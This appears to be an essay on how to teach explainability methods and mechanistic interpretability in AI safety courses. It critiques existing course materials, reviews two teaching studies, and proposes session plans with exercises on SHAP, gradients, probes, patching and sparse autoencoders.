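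The examples can also be very different from the systems that safety researchers worry about. In the Edinburgh workbook on SHAP, students explain a tree-based model that predicts pupils' scores in Portuguese. When Bueff and colleagues asked how to improve the course, the suggestions included adding examples with neural networks and image recognition. But teachers can choose other examples. Northeastern University pairs integrated gradients with a paper on tracing a chatbot's answer to the documents it retrieved.

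It is harder to avoid teaching students to trust weak tools. The Edinburgh course includes a story about Jane, a data scientist who wants her employer to approve a model for loan decisions. She answers each of the stakeholders' questions with another method, from SHAP to inTrees, until they feel confident that they understand the model. She never tests whether an explanation is right. For the final project, students use explanations to convince a stakeholder to accept or reject a model, which rewards persuasion. Bueff and colleagues do include some criticism, telling students about biased models built to fool SHAP. But they also say ICE plots show relationships more accurately when features are highly correlated, even though an ICE curve relies on the same impossible combinations of feature values as a partial dependence plot.

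The concept lectures could mislead students in similar ways. Ciravegna tells students that if a linear probe has low accuracy, the network doesn't use the concept. But the network might use it in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, or the labelled examples might be poor. The Würzburg slides present a positive TCAV sensitivity for a photograph as a sign that the concept is active in it. Yet in the slides' example, which has a linear final layer, the sensitivity is the same for every photograph, so one without stripes gets the same score as a photograph of a zebra.

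Teaching circuits first doesn't remove this risk. Cambridge's 2025 slides credit automated circuit discovery with "consistent, reproducible results", though the same table mentions its sensitivity to settings and data. Méloux and colleagues' later results on unstable circuits support the caveat about sensitivity, not the claim of consistency. Minneker ranks behavioural testing as the weakest kind of evidence and path patching, which follows an effect from one component to another, as the strongest. That ranking suits questions about mechanism, but finding out whether an answer depended on a particular passage doesn't require a circuit.

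Some teachers of mechanistic interpretability present doubts about the field before teaching its methods. In *AI Interpretability*, a Berkeley reading group, participants read two essays by the researcher Neel Nanda that question the field's most ambitious goals, then start on the methods the following week.

Either order can therefore produce overconfident students, and the exercises probably matter more than the order. One question in the Edinburgh workbook asks for the five most important features "driving this model's decisions". A student can get full marks by reading the SHAP chart correctly, even if the chart is misleading. One of Würzburg's sample exam questions asks what is wrong with turning pixels black in LIME and what to do instead. To answer it, a student has to know how the method can fail.

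### Evidence from teaching

Bueff and colleagues collected questionnaires from 16 students, 14 of whom had been unfamiliar with explainable AI before the course. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the benefit to their understanding at 4.56 on average, but their confidence in applying the methods to their own models at only 3.5. The researchers also report a total of 12,050 on a standard course-quality questionnaire. This total is hard to interpret by itself, but if it adds up 16 people's answers to 12 questions, the average answer was about 63 on a scale from −100 to 100, slightly above "agree" (50).

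The researchers also examined 19 students' assignments on SHAP. Every student passed and answered at least six of the eight questions correctly. They could run the code but did worse at comparing the importance of features or interpreting the charts. This is the most useful finding for a safety course, because running the code is easier than understanding the results.

The study has major limitations. It had no comparison group, and the ratings came from the students themselves. Bueff and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't analysed the assignments systematically. They claim the feedback shows that students retained the material well, but a questionnaire at the end of a course can't measure what students remember later.

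Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, describes a different approach, used in a master's course she helped create at the University of Amsterdam on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency in AI. Students attended lectures, discussed papers and worked in groups to reproduce published research. Her account covers two academic years and draws on feedback from students and from the ML Reproducibility Challenge, an initiative for checking published results. The format seems well suited to explanation methods, since a student who reruns a paper has to find out which baseline, random seed or kernel width the result depends on. But Lučić was studying how to teach responsible AI to a technical audience, a much broader subject than explanation methods.

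Neither study compares the two orders, so for now the choice between them has to rest on argument. Bueff and colleagues said they had no empirical comparisons and believed their paper was the first of its kind. Northeastern University invites students to join a study of learning outcomes, but one course taught in one order can't show which order works better. A proper test would randomly assign students to one order or the other for the same number of hours. At the end, both groups would look for a planted flaw in a new model and judge a circuit that the teacher knows to be wrong.

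### Three sessions

The arguments favour a compromise in which students learn a few textbook methods, chosen because their errors recur when people study the inside of language models, and see an example of each one failing. A safety course could cover this in three two-hour sessions if students already know how a transformer works.

**Session 1: Shapley values.** Students read Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* and work on the toy model of film reviews from the start of this subject, which adds 0.4 if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or both. For a review with both words, they calculate that each has a Shapley value of 0.2 when absent words are deleted. Then they delete one of the words and find that the score doesn't change. Afterwards they should be able to state what an attribution measures and write down a test that could prove their interpretation of it wrong.

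**Session 2 covers gradients.** Students read Munn and Pitman's *Explainability for Image Data* on integrated gradients and Sankaran's notes on the scrambling tests. They use gradients to estimate the effect of each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on one behaviour, then patch the ten heads with the highest estimates and the ten with the lowest. They include the lowest because a saturated head can affect the behaviour and still get a low estimate. Afterwards, students should be able to recognise saturation and name a suitable control for a gradient method.

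**Session 3** covers concepts and probes. Students read Li's *Detecting Concepts* and train a probe to tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They repeat the training with arbitrary labels, then steer the model along the probe's direction and see whether its choice of verb changes. Afterwards they should be able to explain why a model can contain information that its output doesn't depend on.

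Three sessions should teach students to ask which prompts, baseline and controls a published circuit depends on, but they won't teach anyone to find a circuit.

### A full course

A longer course can alternate between the two subjects. In the plan below, each textbook method comes just before the corresponding method for studying the inside of a language model, so students see an error in a simple setting and look for it in a harder one a week later.

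| Session | Reading | Exercise | Afterwards, students can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Local surrogates | Molnar, *LIME* | Explain $\lvert x \rvert$ at $x = 1$ with five kernel widths, and report the fit of each line | Check a surrogate before interpreting it |
| 2. Attribution graphs | Barez and colleagues | Switch off a feature in a graph and see whether the original model responds as predicted | Distinguish a good fit from evidence about the mechanism |
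| 3. Shapley values | Molnar, *Shapley Values* | Divide the credit between a coin flip and its copy, with marginal and conditional replacement | State what an attribution compares the input with |
| 4. Activation patching | Hanna and colleagues | Patch the sentence about the war twice, using an altered start year and then a sentence without a year | Choose a second prompt that isolates one question |
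| 5. Gradients | Munn and Pitman; Sankaran | Run the scrambling test on guided backpropagation | Use an untrained network as a control |
| 6. Attribution patching | Zhang and Wang | Estimate the effect of a patch in both directions, then carry out both patches | Recognise saturation inside a network |
| 7. Concept vectors | Li, *Detecting Concepts* | Find the error in the University of Würzburg reading of TCAV | Explain what a positive sensitivity means |
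| 8. Probes and steering | Wu and colleagues | Steer with a probe's direction and with a difference in means | Distinguish detecting a concept from changing it |
| 9. Units in image networks | Molnar, *Learned Features* | Label ten units, then use the labels to predict their response to new images | Test a label on new data |
| 10. Sparse autoencoders | Korznikov and colleagues | Rate features from a trained and a randomised autoencoder without knowing which is which | Judge whether a result beats a random control |

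The two-hour sessions take 20 hours in total, four more than the Cambridge module. For the final project, students could follow Lučić's approach and reproduce one published claim about a language model, adding at least one control missing from the original paper. Teachers should give full marks for a careful negative result. Bau Lab tells its students much the same about their research projects.

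The plan omits partial dependence, permutation importance and influence functions. Students who expect to audit loan or medical models need the first two more than they need sparse autoencoders, so their teacher could replace the last two sessions with Molnar's chapters *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* and *Permutation Feature Importance*. As an exercise, the students could shuffle one of two correlated features in the data for a model they have trained, and list the impossible cases that result.
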